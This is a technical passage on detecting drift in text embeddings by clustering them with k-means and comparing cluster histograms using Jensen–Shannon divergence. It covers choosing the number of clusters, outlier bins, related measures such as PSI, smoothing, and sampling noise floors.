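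These were broad shifts, though, and the newsgroup posts cover only five broad topics. A company that wants to detect a small change in a narrow topic may need many more than ten clusters. Suppose card-reader tickets make up 1% of traffic and their number doubles. If they belong to a cluster with 10% of the traffic, its share rises to 10.9% and the score is about 0.00015 bits. If they have their own cluster, its share rises from 1% to 2% and the score is about 0.0012 bits, eight times as high.

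Finer clusters aren't necessarily better, because the score that chance alone produces also rises with k. Gupta and colleagues suggest increasing k as long as every cluster has enough texts to give sufficient evidence of drift. They propose a binary search for the largest such k but don't say how many texts are enough. Liu and colleagues require at least 50 observed texts per cluster and an expected count of at least 5, which are rules of thumb for the chi-square test. Under the 50-text minimum, 600 comments support at most 12 clusters. A binary search could also miss the largest suitable k, since k-means can produce a tiny cluster at k = 20 but none at k = 25.

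Fiddler recommends starting with 3 to 8 clusters and adjusting to the natural groupings in the data. Most of the paper's experiments use 10. For a company with many kinds of tickets, 3 to 8 seems too low except as a starting point. With 17,000 texts a day, even 50 clusters would average 340 texts each.

Increasing k doesn't guarantee that a small topic gets its own cluster, because ordinary k-means tends to put several centroids in one large group. If half of all tickets are about billing, the extra clusters may just divide billing more finely. *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) proposes a method that makes centroids repel each other, more strongly where there is more data, so that some of them end up in the smaller groups.

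### Texts that belong to no cluster

Every live text, however strange, goes to some cluster. In the worked example, a ticket at (7, 1000) would count as an ordinary member of the right-hand cluster.

Suppose a new topic makes up a fraction ε of the traffic and everything else stays the same. Let p be the baseline histogram and r the histogram of the new topic's texts over the old clusters. The live histogram is

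q = (1 − ε)p + εr, so q − p = ε(r − p)

The score therefore depends on both the number of new texts and how they spread over the clusters. It is zero if r = p, as when the card-reader tickets mentioned earlier spread over the old clusters in the baseline's proportions.

A single new topic will rarely scatter so neatly, because its texts resemble each other and a good encoder places them close together. There is also a geometric reason for strange texts to pile up. For an embedding x of length 1 and a centroid c,

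‖x − c‖² = 1 + ‖c‖² − 2x·c

If a text is about equally unrelated to every cluster, the last term is close to zero for all of them, so the text goes to the cluster with the shortest centroid, which is the loosest cluster. With centroids of length 0.9 and 0.5, the squared distances would be 1.81 and 1.25.

WhyLabs (2023), a company that made monitoring software, published a demonstration in which strange texts did pile up in one cluster. It ran a classifier on newsgroup posts for seven days and added Spanish text on the last three. Each cluster's share of the posts stayed similar for the first four days, and then far more posts fell nearest to the cluster for items for sale. The classifier also performed worse from the fifth day. The histogram changed when the Spanish text arrived, but an engineer who trusted the cluster's name would have looked for an increase in advertisements.

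A simple remedy is to add a bin for texts that are far from every centroid. The team could set the limit at the distance that 99% of baseline texts fall within, so the new bin starts with 1% of the baseline. If card-reader tickets then make up 7% of traffic and all of them are beyond the limit, the bin's share rises to about 8% and the score to 0.023 bits, even if the other clusters keep their relative sizes. *Automated Change Detection and Reactive Clustering in Multivariate Streaming Data* (2013) applies a similar idea outside text, with a detector that signals a change when new data do not fit the existing clusters.

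The outside bin works better with a separate distance limit for each cluster, though this takes more baseline texts. Texts in loose clusters lie farther from their centroids than texts in tight ones, so a single limit would flag ordinary texts in the loose clusters and miss strange texts near the tight ones. The limits should be set using texts that weren't used to fit the centroids, or too many live texts will end up in the outside bin. The bin only helps when new texts are far from the existing centroids. Card-reader tickets, for example, may well be as close to the centroid for app problems as many app tickets are, in which case the bin would miss them.

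### Changes inside a cluster

The histogram records only how many texts each cluster contains, so it can't show changes within a cluster. Suppose one cluster holds only tickets about refunds and tickets about invoices, each making up 10% of all tickets. If refunds rise to 18% and invoices fall to 2%, the cluster still holds 20% of all tickets and the score doesn't change.

Liu and colleagues call a bin like this an offset partition. A bin is offset when the total absolute change in density across it, ∫|p(x) − q(x)|dx, is larger than the change in its overall share, |∫p(x)dx − ∫q(x)dx|. This means that some increases and decreases inside the bin cancel out. In the refund example, the first quantity is at least 0.16 and the second is exactly 0.

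They advise making the bins compact and avoiding bins that stretch across the gaps between groups. This favors using clusters over a grid or a tree, and using as many clusters as the data support. No set of bins can rule out cancellation, because nobody knows in advance which way the data will move, and merging points into bins can only reduce the measured divergence.

Another option is to record each text's distance to its nearest centroid and monitor those distances as an ordinary numeric column. In the earlier example of two coordinates that switch from always matching to always differing, the cluster shares might not change, but the distance to the nearest centroid would go from 0 to 2 for every text. WhyLabs logs each text's distance to every centroid and which centroid is closest. Fiddler's guide also lists centroid distances as part of its drift calculation, but the published algorithm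 uses only the shares.

The monitor already has to compute the distances, so recording them takes almost no extra work. However, they don't reveal a change in which texts move around the centroid while staying the same distance from it. They also tend to change for unimportant reasons, such as shorter tickets, so they are better as a second signal than as a replacement for the histogram.

### Do distances still mean anything in 300 dimensions?

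Assigning texts to the nearest centroid makes sense only if some centroids are clearly nearer than others. If every coordinate were an independent draw from the same normal distribution, the squared distance between two random texts would have a standard deviation of √(2/d) times its average, where d is the number of dimensions. This ratio is 100% for two dimensions, 8% for 300 and under 4% for 1,536. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports that the gap between the nearest and farthest neighbours collapses in this way as dimensions are added, and concludes that nearest-neighbour search becomes ill-posed.

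Yet search engines successfully use embeddings with thousands of dimensions every day. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues, 2025) starts from this puzzle. It uses a 1999 definition under which a search problem is unstable if the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest approaches 1 as dimensions are added. If distances in the data keep varying by a substantial fraction of their average, and the database is large enough, the nearest neighbours remain meaningful.

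Distances between text embeddings vary more than distances between random vectors because the embeddings' coordinates are far from independent. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) embedded 10,000 Wikipedia texts and estimated that the encoders used between about 11 and 81 dimensions. The encoder gte-Qwen2 produces 3,584 numbers per text but used only about 11 dimensions when prompted for embeddings suited to clustering, and about 38 when prompted for embeddings suited to judging similarity. For random vectors in 20 dimensions, the formula above would give a spread of 32%, which is more than enough to tell centroids apart. This rough comparison suggests that near-equal distances are less of a problem for the monitor than the raw number of dimensions implies.

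A related problem is hubness, in which a few points are among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (Nielsen and Hansen, 2023) found strong hubness in the newsgroup posts with all four of the widely used encoders it tested, but much less in news articles and in questions from Yahoo Answers. The newsgroup data contained 268 texts that were empty or had only spaces. Some of these were among the largest hubs, and 10 were among the ten nearest neighbours of more than 100 other texts. This is a good reason to remove such texts before fitting clusters.

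Nielsen and Hansen studied neighbours among texts, whereas a monitor compares texts with centroids, so their numbers don't carry over directly. But they note that points near the average of all the data tend to become hubs, and a centroid near that average could likewise attract a disproportionate share of texts. Their best remedy reshapes every coordinate to follow a normal distribution, then replaces distances with the probability that two points are each other's nearest neighbour. It cut classification errors on the newsgroup posts by 7–9% but did little where hubness was already low. It also depends on the whole collection of texts, so it is awkward for a monitor whose bins must stay the same from day to day. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) lists eleven methods for reducing hubness and notes that few researchers have asked whether hubs are always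 harmful.

### Centring the vectors and cutting dimensions

Embeddings also tend to crowd together in one direction. A 2019 study, described in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026), found that vectors from BERT and GPT-2 lie in a narrow cone, so two random sentences look similar. Later work found clusters inside the cone whose vectors are more evenly spread than the full set. In *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) describe each embedding as the sum of a text-specific part and a mean vector μ shared by all texts. Among five encoders they examined closely, the length of μ ranged from 0.19 for a small MiniLM model to 0.85 for a large E5 model. For embeddings of length 1, the average cosine similarity between two random texts is the square of μ's length, or about 0.04 for MiniLM and 0.72 for E5.

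Subtracting the mean from every vector doesn't change the k-means clusters, because the shared part cancels when one vector is subtracted from another, leaving every Euclidean distance the same. Centring makes a difference only if the vectors are then rescaled to length 1. On a large set of benchmark tasks, Ren and colleagues found that centring alone changed the five encoders' average scores by at most 0.14 percentage points, while centring and rescaling improved them by between 0.03 and 0.59 points.

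These gains are small, and none of the tasks was drift detection. A team that tries centring should use the baseline's mean for live texts too, because centring each day's texts on their own mean would erase any drift that moved all the texts together. Whitening, a stronger correction, rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction. It made all five encoders worse, by 0.64 to 5.18 points, probably because some of the unevenness reflects real structure in the texts.

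Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the baseline varies most, and the monitor can keep only those. This saves time and memory and removes some noise, but how much clustering performance drops depends on the encoder. When Tsukagoshi and Sasano truncated embeddings to their first 128 coordinates, gte-Qwen2 lost about 0.8 points on clustering tasks and E5-large lost about 13, even though E5-large had fewer coordinates to begin with. Reducing the embeddings with PCA instead produced the same general trends.

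PCA has another drawback for a drift monitor that such benchmarks don't measure. It chooses its directions from the baseline, so a new topic may differ from old ones mainly in a direction that PCA has discarded. For example, before card readers existed, the tickets might hardly have varied along the direction that separates hardware from software. A sudden increase in the average length of the discarded parts of the vectors could serve as another warning signal, but few teams will want to maintain a second monitor.

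### Other ways to divide the space

Equal-intensity k-means, from Liu and colleagues, starts with the text whose nearest neighbour is farthest away, groups it with its closest neighbours until the group holds 1/k of the data, and sets that group aside. It repeats this until no texts are left. The groups' means become the starting centroids for k-means. The method then multiplies the distances to each centroid by e^(θ(r−1)), where r is the cluster's share of the data. This shrinks the distances to small clusters the most, so they gain texts from large ones. The method tries values of θ from 0 to 1.5, and if some cluster still has fewer than 50 texts, it reduces k by one and starts again.

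They compared it with ordinary k-means and two tree-based methods, using the chi-square test in each case. The synthetic data had two dimensions, and the real data, from sources such as particle physics and insect sensors, had 3 to 50.

| Method | Changes missed, synthetic data | False alarms, synthetic data | Changes missed, real data | False alarms, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-intensity k-means | 58.5% | 4.3% | 32.6% | 4.5% |
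| Ordinary k-means | 66.0% | 3.4% | 33.7% | 2.4% |
| kdqTree (the tree scheme from 2006) | 59.4% | 4.4% | 38.5% | 3.6% |
| QuantTree | 70.8% | 4.4% | 57.2% | 4.8% |

On the real data, equal-intensity k-means missed about one percentage point fewer changes than ordinary k-means but had almost twice the rate of false alarms. A slightly lower threshold might have let ordinary k-means catch as many changes. Both cluster-based methods had a large and clearer advantage over QuantTree on these data, mostly because of two datasets that the researchers had built from several distinct groups.

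Boracchi and colleagues judged QuantTree more favourably. In their experiments it detected more changes than a histogram whose bins were the regions nearest to randomly chosen data points. That histogram resembles k-means without the fitting, so it's a weak substitute for a cluster histogram. Each of their synthetic datasets also came from a single Gaussian distribution, with no clusters to find. They recommend applying PCA before QuantTree so that its splits line up with the directions in which the data vary. QuantTree's main advantage is still that users can calculate alarm thresholds without knowing how their data are distributed. *Change Detection in Multivariate data streams* (Nogara Notarianni, Leveni and colleagues, 2024) combines a later version, Kernel-QuantTree, with a running average that gives more weight to recent data, to monitor a stream continuously.

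None of these comparisons used text embeddings. Text usually comes in groups, which favours clusters, but the case for k-means over its rivals on text is based mostly on analogy with the data that these comparisons used.

Density-based methods such as DBSCAN define a cluster as a crowded region surrounded by emptier space. Gupta and colleagues describe their bins as regions of high density, but that fits DBSCAN better than k-means, which divides up all of space, including the empty parts. Density-based methods don't need k in advance, and they leave isolated texts unassigned, which provides an outside bin automatically. However, they need other settings that determine how crowded a region must be, and density is hard to estimate in hundreds of dimensions, so people often compress the vectors first. The basic algorithm also has no rule for assigning new texts to old clusters, so a monitor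 would have to add one and keep both the rule and the compression step fixed.

Topic models give bins that are easier to interpret. A classic topic model, such as latent Dirichlet allocation, works from word counts and describes each text as a mixture of topics, perhaps 70% billing and 30% login problems. Averaging the mixtures over a day gives a histogram. This suits long emails about several subjects, since k-means has to assign each email to a single cluster. But the vocabulary is fixed when the model is fitted, so a new product name isn't counted until someone refits the model.

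If the baseline has labels, a team can skip clustering and use the mean vector of each category as a centroid, which WhyLabs's software also allows. The bins then have names and don't depend on a random seed. However, they are only as fine as the categories, so if a classifier has no category for hardware, its monitor would have no hardware bin. A language model can also sort texts into named categories directly, without centroids. For a team without labels, k-means with saved centroids, several starting points and an outside bin is a reasonable default, mainly because it takes little compute and every step is easy to repeat.

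## Comparing the two histograms with Jensen–Shannon divergence

Once every live text has a cluster, the monitor can compare each cluster's share of the baseline texts with its share of the live texts. Suppose the bookkeeping company uses four clusters: billing, login problems, bugs, and mobile-app problems. In that order, the baseline histogram is P = (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) and the production histogram is Q = (0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.25). Most of the new card-reader tickets were assigned to the mobile-app cluster, which has grown from 10% of tickets to 25%.

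### Kullback–Leibler divergence and empty clusters

Jensen–Shannon divergence builds on an older measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If pⱼ and qⱼ are the two shares of cluster j,

KL(P‖Q) = Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

The logarithm is positive for clusters that are more common in P and negative for clusters that are more common in Q. KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over texts drawn from P. Natural logarithms give a result in nats and base-2 logarithms give one in bits; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. In the example, KL(P‖Q) is 0.078 nats.

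Reversing the order of the two histograms changes the result, with KL(Q‖P) equal to 0.097 nats. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, points out that the divergence responds more to disappearing clusters when the baseline comes first and more to emerging clusters when production comes first. Ba prefers production first because a monitor is meant to detect whether traffic has moved away from what the model learned.

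KL divergence can also be infinite, which is a worse problem. If no ticket in the window falls in the fourth cluster, then q₄ = 0, and KL(P‖Q) is infinite because it divides p₄ by q₄. This would happen even if the cluster held only one of the 500,000 baseline texts, so an hour with no tickets in a tiny cluster would produce the highest possible score. KL(Q‖P) is infinite when live texts appear in a cluster with no baseline texts. That is rarer, because k-means normally leaves at least one baseline text in every cluster, but it can happen if the team computes the baseline shares from texts it held out from the clustering.

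### Comparing both histograms with their average

Lin (1991), in *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy*, introduced measures that avoid this problem. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each histogram with the average of the two, M = (P + Q)/2, instead of comparing them with each other:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

If a cluster holds any texts in P or Q, it also has a positive share in M, so the formula never divides by zero. The share in M is at least half the share in P, so pⱼ/mⱼ is at most 2 and its logarithm is at most ln 2. The same is true of Q. JSD therefore can't exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, or 1 bit, and it reaches this maximum only when the histograms have no cluster in common. Swapping P and Q just swaps the two halves of the formula, so JSD is symmetric.

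In the example, M is (0.35, 0.275, 0.20, 0.175). KL(P‖M) is 0.0236 nats and KL(Q‖M) is 0.0191 nats, so JSD is 0.0213 nats, or 0.0308 bits.

The documentation of dit, a Python library for information theory, explains this number in *Jensen-Shannon Divergence* using two urns of coloured balls. With tickets instead of balls, someone tosses a fair coin to choose between the baseline and the production window, draws a random ticket from the chosen one, and reveals only the ticket's cluster. JSD is the average amount of information that the cluster gives about the toss. The result of the toss contains 1 bit of information, and here the cluster provides about 3% of it on average.

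The sum can also be split by cluster:

| Cluster | Baseline | Production | Average | Contribution to JSD (bits) | Share of JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.350 | 0.0052 | 17% |
| Login problems | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.0016 | 5% |
| Bugs | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0 | 0% |
| Mobile app | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.0240 | 78% |

The mobile-app cluster changed by 15 percentage points and billing by 10, but mobile-app contributes more than four times as much to the JSD because its change is much larger relative to its size. No cluster's contribution to JSD can be negative. KL divergence is harder to split up by cluster because its terms can be negative. For example, the mobile-app term in KL(P‖Q) is −0.092 nats, even though that cluster changed the most. The JSD contributions help an engineer decide which clusters to look at first, but they don't show whether a cluster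 grew or shrank.

A cluster that is empty in one histogram adds half of its share in the other histogram to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measured in bits. For example, a cluster with 1% of the baseline texts and no live texts adds 0.005 bits, whereas it would make KL(P‖Q) infinite.

### Divergence or distance?

The square root of JSD, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, is a metric. This means it is symmetric, is zero only for identical histograms, and obeys the triangle inequality (the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C). Endres and Schindelin (2003) presented an early version of this result in *A new metric for probability distributions*. Okamura (2025) proved in *Metrization of Powers of the Jensen–Shannon Divergence* that no power of JSD above one half, including JSD itself, is a metric.

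An example in Cook's *Turning K-L divergence into a metric* can be applied to a cluster whose share grows from 10% to 20% and then to 30%, with everything else in a second cluster. The Jensen–Shannon distances of the two steps add up to 0.1817, slightly more than the direct distance of 0.1801. The population stability index (PSI), a measure from credit scoring, violates the triangle inequality because its two steps add up to 0.135, less than the direct value of 0.270.

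Adding up weekly JSD scores can understate slow drift, because the triangle inequality applies to the square root of JSD, not to JSD itself. Suppose a team compares each week with the week before and finds a JSD of 0.001 bits every time. Each step is a distance of about 0.032, so ten steps in the same direction could add up to almost 0.32. That is a divergence of almost 0.1 bits, ten times the sum of the weekly scores. Comparing each week with a fixed baseline avoids the problem because it measures the total change directly.

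With a single threshold, a team can use either the divergence or its square root, the distance. The square root preserves the order of the scores, so an alarm set at a divergence of 0.01 goes off on the same days as one set at a distance of 0.1. A threshold copied from one tool to another can produce different alarms, because tools differ in the base of the logarithm and in whether they take the square root.

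The *jensenshannon* function in SciPy, a Python library, returns the distance, which is the square root of the divergence. It uses natural logarithms by default. On the four-cluster example it returns 0.146 by default and 0.175 with base 2. Someone who mistook the result for the divergence in bits, which is 0.0308, would think the drift was about five times as large as it is. The function also rescales its inputs to add up to 1, so it accepts raw counts. The dit package returns the divergence, and ELKI, a data-mining toolkit, has separate functions for the divergence and the distance. A user's report on GitHub describes another package that labels its output a "distance" but returns the divergence.

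*Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures and a New Inequality Relating f-Divergences* (2015) uses "Jensen-Shannon divergence" as another name for capacitory discrimination, which adds the two KL terms without the factor of ½ and so is twice as large as the usual divergence.

The quickest way to find out what a tool computes is to give it the four-cluster example:

| Result | What the tool computes |
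|---|---|
| 0.0213 | Divergence in nats |
| 0.0308 | Divergence in bits |
| 0.146 | Distance, natural logarithm |
| 0.175 | Distance, base 2 |
| 0.0427 or 0.0615 | Divergence without the ½, in nats or bits |

### Small shifts and the population stability index

PSI is the usual drift measure in credit scoring, and many monitoring tools offer it as an alternative to JSD. Its formula is

PSI(P, Q) = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

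which equals KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P). Statisticians know the same quantity as Jeffreys divergence, as *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) notes. It is symmetric, but it has no upper limit and becomes infinite if a cluster is empty on either side.

PSI in the example is 0.078 + 0.097 = 0.175. This happens to match the base-2 Jensen–Shannon distance, but the two measures scale differently. If all the changes in the example were half as large, the distance would fall to roughly half and PSI to roughly a quarter.

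PSI and JSD are closely related when shifts are small. For one cluster, let m be the average share and δ half the difference, so that p = m + δ and q = m − δ, and let x = δ/m. The cluster's contribution to JSD in nats is

(m/2) [(1 + x) ln(1 + x) + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)] = (m/2) (x² + x⁴/6 + …)

When x is small, only the first term matters. It equals δ²/(2m), or (p − q)²/(8m). Adding up the clusters gives

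JSD ≈ (1/8) Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ)² / mⱼ

The same substitution turns the cluster's contribution to PSI into 4m(x² + x⁴/3 + …), whose first term is (p − q)²/m. PSI is therefore about 8 times JSD in nats, and never less than 8 times, because every later term in the PSI series is larger than the matching term in 8 × JSD.

In the example, the approximation gives 0.0208 nats, which is 2.6% below the true value. The ratio of PSI to JSD is 8.2. The approximation never exceeds the true JSD, because the terms it omits are all positive. *On Relations Between Tight Bounds for Symmetric f-Divergences and Binary Divergences* (2022) includes the same inequality and a tighter version.

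Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures for Credit Risk Model Monitoring*, confirmed the ratio by simulation. They drew 10,000 pairs of histograms, with 10 bins and 500 observations per histogram, that differed only because of sampling. PSI averaged 0.0183 and JSD averaged 0.0023 nats. Their formula has the baseline share in the denominator instead of the average, mⱼ, which makes little difference when the histograms are almost the same. But on the four-cluster example it would give 0.0323 nats, about 50% too high, so the version with mⱼ is safer for real drift.

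The factor of 8 makes it possible to translate PSI's rules of thumb. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data-quality measures for medical AI, treats a PSI below 0.1 as a very slight change and one above 0.2 as significant. Ba gives the usual industrial cut-offs as 0.10 and 0.25, and the credit-risk framework puts significant change at just 0.10. For small shifts, these correspond to:

| PSI | JSD (bits) | Jensen–Shannon distance (base 2) |
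|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.018 | 0.13 |
| 0.20 | 0.036 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.21 |

A team that switched from PSI to JSD in bits and kept its threshold at 0.1 would get no alarm until PSI reached at least 0.55. Sampling noise also raises the score, so whether any of these cut-offs makes sense also depends on the amount of traffic.

### Total variation, Hellinger and chi-square

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes, ½ Σⱼ |pⱼ − qⱼ|. It is the easiest measure to explain because it equals the smallest share of texts that would have to change cluster to turn one histogram into the other. Hellinger distance is the square root of ½ Σⱼ (√pⱼ − √qⱼ)². Chi-square divergence, which underlies Pearson's test, is Σⱼ (qⱼ − pⱼ)²/pⱼ.

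| Measure | Value in the example | Maximum | If a cluster is empty on one side | Mobile-app cluster's share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSD | 0.0308 bits | 1 bit | Finite | 78% |
| PSI | 0.175 | None | Infinite | 78% |
| Total variation | 0.150 | 1 | Finite | 50% |
| Hellinger distance | 0.147 | 1 | Finite | 78% (of the squared distance) |
| Chi-square | 0.258 | None | Infinite if the baseline side is empty | 87% |

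A change from 1% to 2% adds the same amount to total variation as a change from 40% to 41%, but it adds 27 times as much to JSD. This sensitivity to changes in small shares is usually useful for drift monitoring, because a new topic tends to start small.

Chi-square is much more sensitive to growth in tiny clusters than PSI, JSD, or total variation. Suppose a cluster with 0.01% of the baseline grows to 1% of traffic. That cluster alone adds 0.98 to chi-square, almost four times the entire score in the example. It adds 0.046 to PSI, about a quarter of the example's score, and 0.0046 bits to JSD, about 15% of the example's score. For total variation, it adds 3% of the example's score. Chi-square is a good choice if a tiny cluster represents something dangerous, but for ordinary support tickets the score would be dominated by the smallest clusters, whose shares vary most by chance relative to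 their size.

Hellinger distance behaves almost exactly like the Jensen–Shannon distance in nats, which is 0.146 here. For small shifts, the squared Hellinger distance has the same approximation as JSD, so there is little reason to switch from one to the other.

Total variation also limits JSD. Okamura notes that JSD in bits never exceeds total variation, and the 2015 paper on tight bounds gives the smallest possible JSD for a given total variation. For a total variation of 0.15, JSD must lie between 0.016 and 0.15 bits. It is lowest when two large clusters, with 42.5% and 57.5% of the texts, swap shares, and highest when a cluster with 15% of the texts vanishes and a new one with 15% appears. A JSD score therefore can't be converted into the percentage of texts that have moved, so it makes sense to show total variation next to it on a dashboard.

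### Additive smoothing

Teams that use PSI or KL divergence need a way to deal with empty clusters. Additive smoothing adds a small constant b to the count of every cluster before computing the shares. If nⱼ of the n texts fall in cluster j, the smoothed share is

(nⱼ + b) / (n + kb)

Setting b = 1 gives Laplace smoothing, and b = ½ gives Krichevsky–Trofimov smoothing. Smoothing keeps every cluster's share above zero, so every divergence is finite.

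The score can depend heavily on b. Suppose a window has only 100 tickets, with 45, 33, 22 and 0 in the four clusters. The baseline is large enough that smoothing it makes no visible difference.

| Constant b | PSI | JSD (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 0.052 |
| 0.0001 | 1.16 | 0.052 |
| ½ | 0.30 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.033 |

The tickets are the same in every row, but PSI ranges from 0.22 to infinity. A tiny smoothing constant is the worst choice for PSI because the logarithm of a tiny share is a large negative number. JSD changes much less and doesn't need smoothing, so Ba recommends it as the default when some categories are small.

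Smoothing can still be useful when there are many clusters and few texts. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested it on synthetic data, for example 10,000 random draws from distributions with 1,000 categories. For a measure closely related to JSD, smoothed histograms gave estimates closer to the true value than raw ones did. The paper's error bounds suggest that smoothing helps most when k is large compared with n. With 10 clusters and 17,000 texts a day, Laplace smoothing adds the equivalent of 10 texts and hardly changes the histograms. With 500 clusters and 5,000 texts, it adds the equivalent of 500, which pulls both histograms noticeably towards equal shares and can hide real drift.

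### Why the score is a lower bound

The two histograms contain much less information than the texts. The chain rule for KL divergence shows exactly how much the comparison loses. Since each text belongs to exactly one cluster,

KL(texts) = KL(clusters) + Σ_c p(c) · KL(texts within cluster c)

KL(texts) compares the probabilities of individual texts, KL(clusters) compares the two cluster histograms, and the last term compares the two distributions of texts within each cluster, weighted by the cluster's share p(c) of the baseline. KL divergence is never negative, so KL(clusters) can't exceed KL(texts). The same holds for JSD, because the chain rule applies to both KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M).

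In the earlier example, the changes in refunds and invoices cancel out inside one cluster, so the monitor's score is zero. If refunds and invoices had separate clusters, the score would be 0.029 bits, nearly as much as in the four-cluster example. The true divergence between the texts is therefore at least 0.029 bits, all of which is lost when the two topics share a cluster.

If a monitor compared support tickets directly, JSD would be close to 1 bit every day, because almost every ticket is unique and the baseline and the production window would have practically no text in common. Clustering makes the comparison possible by treating similar texts as the same, so a low score never proves that the texts have stayed the same.

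Pillutla and colleagues prove that, with a suitable division into k cells, the part of the divergence that is lost shrinks in proportion to 1/k. When sampling error is included, their theory suggests that k should grow with the cube root of the number of texts. Ignoring constants, that would be about 26 clusters for 17,000 texts. But the proof shows only that such a division exists. Finding it would require knowing both distributions in advance, and k-means on the baseline isn't guaranteed to produce one.

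### Evidence from MAUVE

The best evidence on how loose the bound is comes from research on text generators. MAUVE, the measure that Seegmiller and Preum applied to chatbot prompts, was designed to score how closely a model's writing resembles human writing. It embeds samples of both, clusters the embeddings and compares the two cluster histograms. It uses every mixture λP + (1 − λ)Q, not just the even mixture M, plots the KL divergences from P and from Q to each one, and computes a score from the area under the resulting curve. JSD corresponds to the point on that curve where λ = ½.

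In *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) tested whether the cluster histograms are a good substitute for the distributions of texts. They compared 5,000 human texts with 5,000 from each of eight generators: four sizes of GPT-2, each with two sampling methods. They took embeddings from the largest GPT-2 model, reduced them with PCA and sorted them into 500 clusters.

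Pimentel and colleagues found that cluster-based probabilities correlated negatively with the generator's true probabilities for all four model sizes, so texts the generator was more likely to write tended to fall in clusters with a lower share. Probabilities from a simple model that counts sequences of five words correlated strongly and positively with the true ones. The researchers conclude that the divergence between clusters is probably a poor estimate of the divergence between texts.

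But the cluster-based scores agreed better with human judgements of quality than the scores based on whole texts. JSD on the clusters did slightly better than MAUVE's own formula. So a cluster score can be useful even if it poorly approximates the quantity it is supposed to estimate, and for a monitor it makes sense to ask which changes in the texts affect its cluster histogram.

Pimentel and colleagues tested this too, by altering 2,500 human texts and comparing them with another 2,500 unaltered ones. Removing every "a", "an" and "the" barely changed the score. Cutting the texts to a third of their length had more effect. The score also rose when they swapped the first halves of texts at random, which kept individual sentences intact but broke the connection between them. Removing all common function words, or shuffling all the words in each text, made the texts look completely different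 from the unaltered ones.

These results come from GPT-2's vector for the last word of each text, so a modern sentence encoder might give different results for some of the changes. Still, they suggest that a monitor could miss a purely grammatical change, such as more tickets from customers who leave out articles, but react to a change in the order of a contact form's fields.

In the same experiments, clusters fitted on newsgroup posts were much better at predicting the topic of a newsgroup post than clusters fitted on general web pages, which were of little use. A company should therefore fit its clusters on its own tickets rather than reuse centroids from a general collection.

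The choice of divergence mattered much less. All the divergences that Pimentel and colleagues computed from the clusters ranked the altered texts in the same order. Pillutla and colleagues likewise found perfect agreement between variants of MAUVE that used different divergences of this type. These comparisons involved fairly large changes, and Pimentel and colleagues smoothed their histograms, so the results barely tested how the measures differ in treating empty clusters. Those differences are a good reason to prefer JSD to PSI for monitoring, but a team with limited time would gain more from testing encoders and clusters than from testing divergences.

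MAUVE fits its clusters on both samples together, while the drift monitor fits them on the baseline alone. If card-reader tickets were common enough, joint clustering could give them their own cluster, with almost no baseline tickets in it, which would raise the score sharply. The monitor has to put them in old clusters, so when a new topic appears it probably loses even more of the difference between the texts than MAUVE does. Joint clustering can't replace the fixed clusters for the daily score because it would give every window different bins. But a team could run it once a month to look for new topics that the monitor has put in old clusters.

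## Sampling noise, time windows and alert thresholds

Two random samples of the same traffic almost never have exactly the same cluster shares. Jensen–Shannon divergence can't be negative, so these chance differences never cancel out, and the drift score is above zero even when nothing has changed. The score that sampling alone produces is called the noise floor. Setting the alert threshold close to it causes frequent false alarms, while setting it far above misses real drift.

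### How high the noise floor is

The small-shift approximation, JSD ≈ (1/8) Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ)² / mⱼ, gives the average height of the noise floor. Suppose the baseline has n texts, the production window has N, and a cluster's true share is m in both. Sampling gives the difference between the two measured shares a variance of m(1 − m)(1/n + 1/N), so the cluster adds (1 − m)(1/n + 1/N)/8 to the score on average. Over all k clusters, the terms 1 − m add up to k − 1. The average score without drift is therefore about

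(k − 1)/8 · (1/n + 1/N) nats

Stewart (2019), in *Jensen-Shannon Divergence: Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, derived the full distribution. For large samples of independent texts,

JSD ≈ (1/8)(1/n + 1/N) · χ² nats

where χ² is a chi-square variable with k − 1 degrees of freedom, the sum of k − 1 squared draws from a standard normal distribution. Grosse, Bernaola-Galvan and colleagues (2002), in *Analysis of symbolic sequences using the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, had earlier approximated the mean, variance and distribution of the divergence in random sequences, to help them divide DNA into stretches of different composition.

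With 10 clusters and a baseline of 2,500 texts, the formula gives:

| Texts in window | Average JSD without drift (bits) | 99th percentile of JSD (bits) | 99th percentile of the distance (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.017 | 0.041 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 0.0039 | 0.0094 | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 0.00097 | 0.0023 | 0.05 |
| 50,000 | 0.00068 | 0.0016 | 0.04 |

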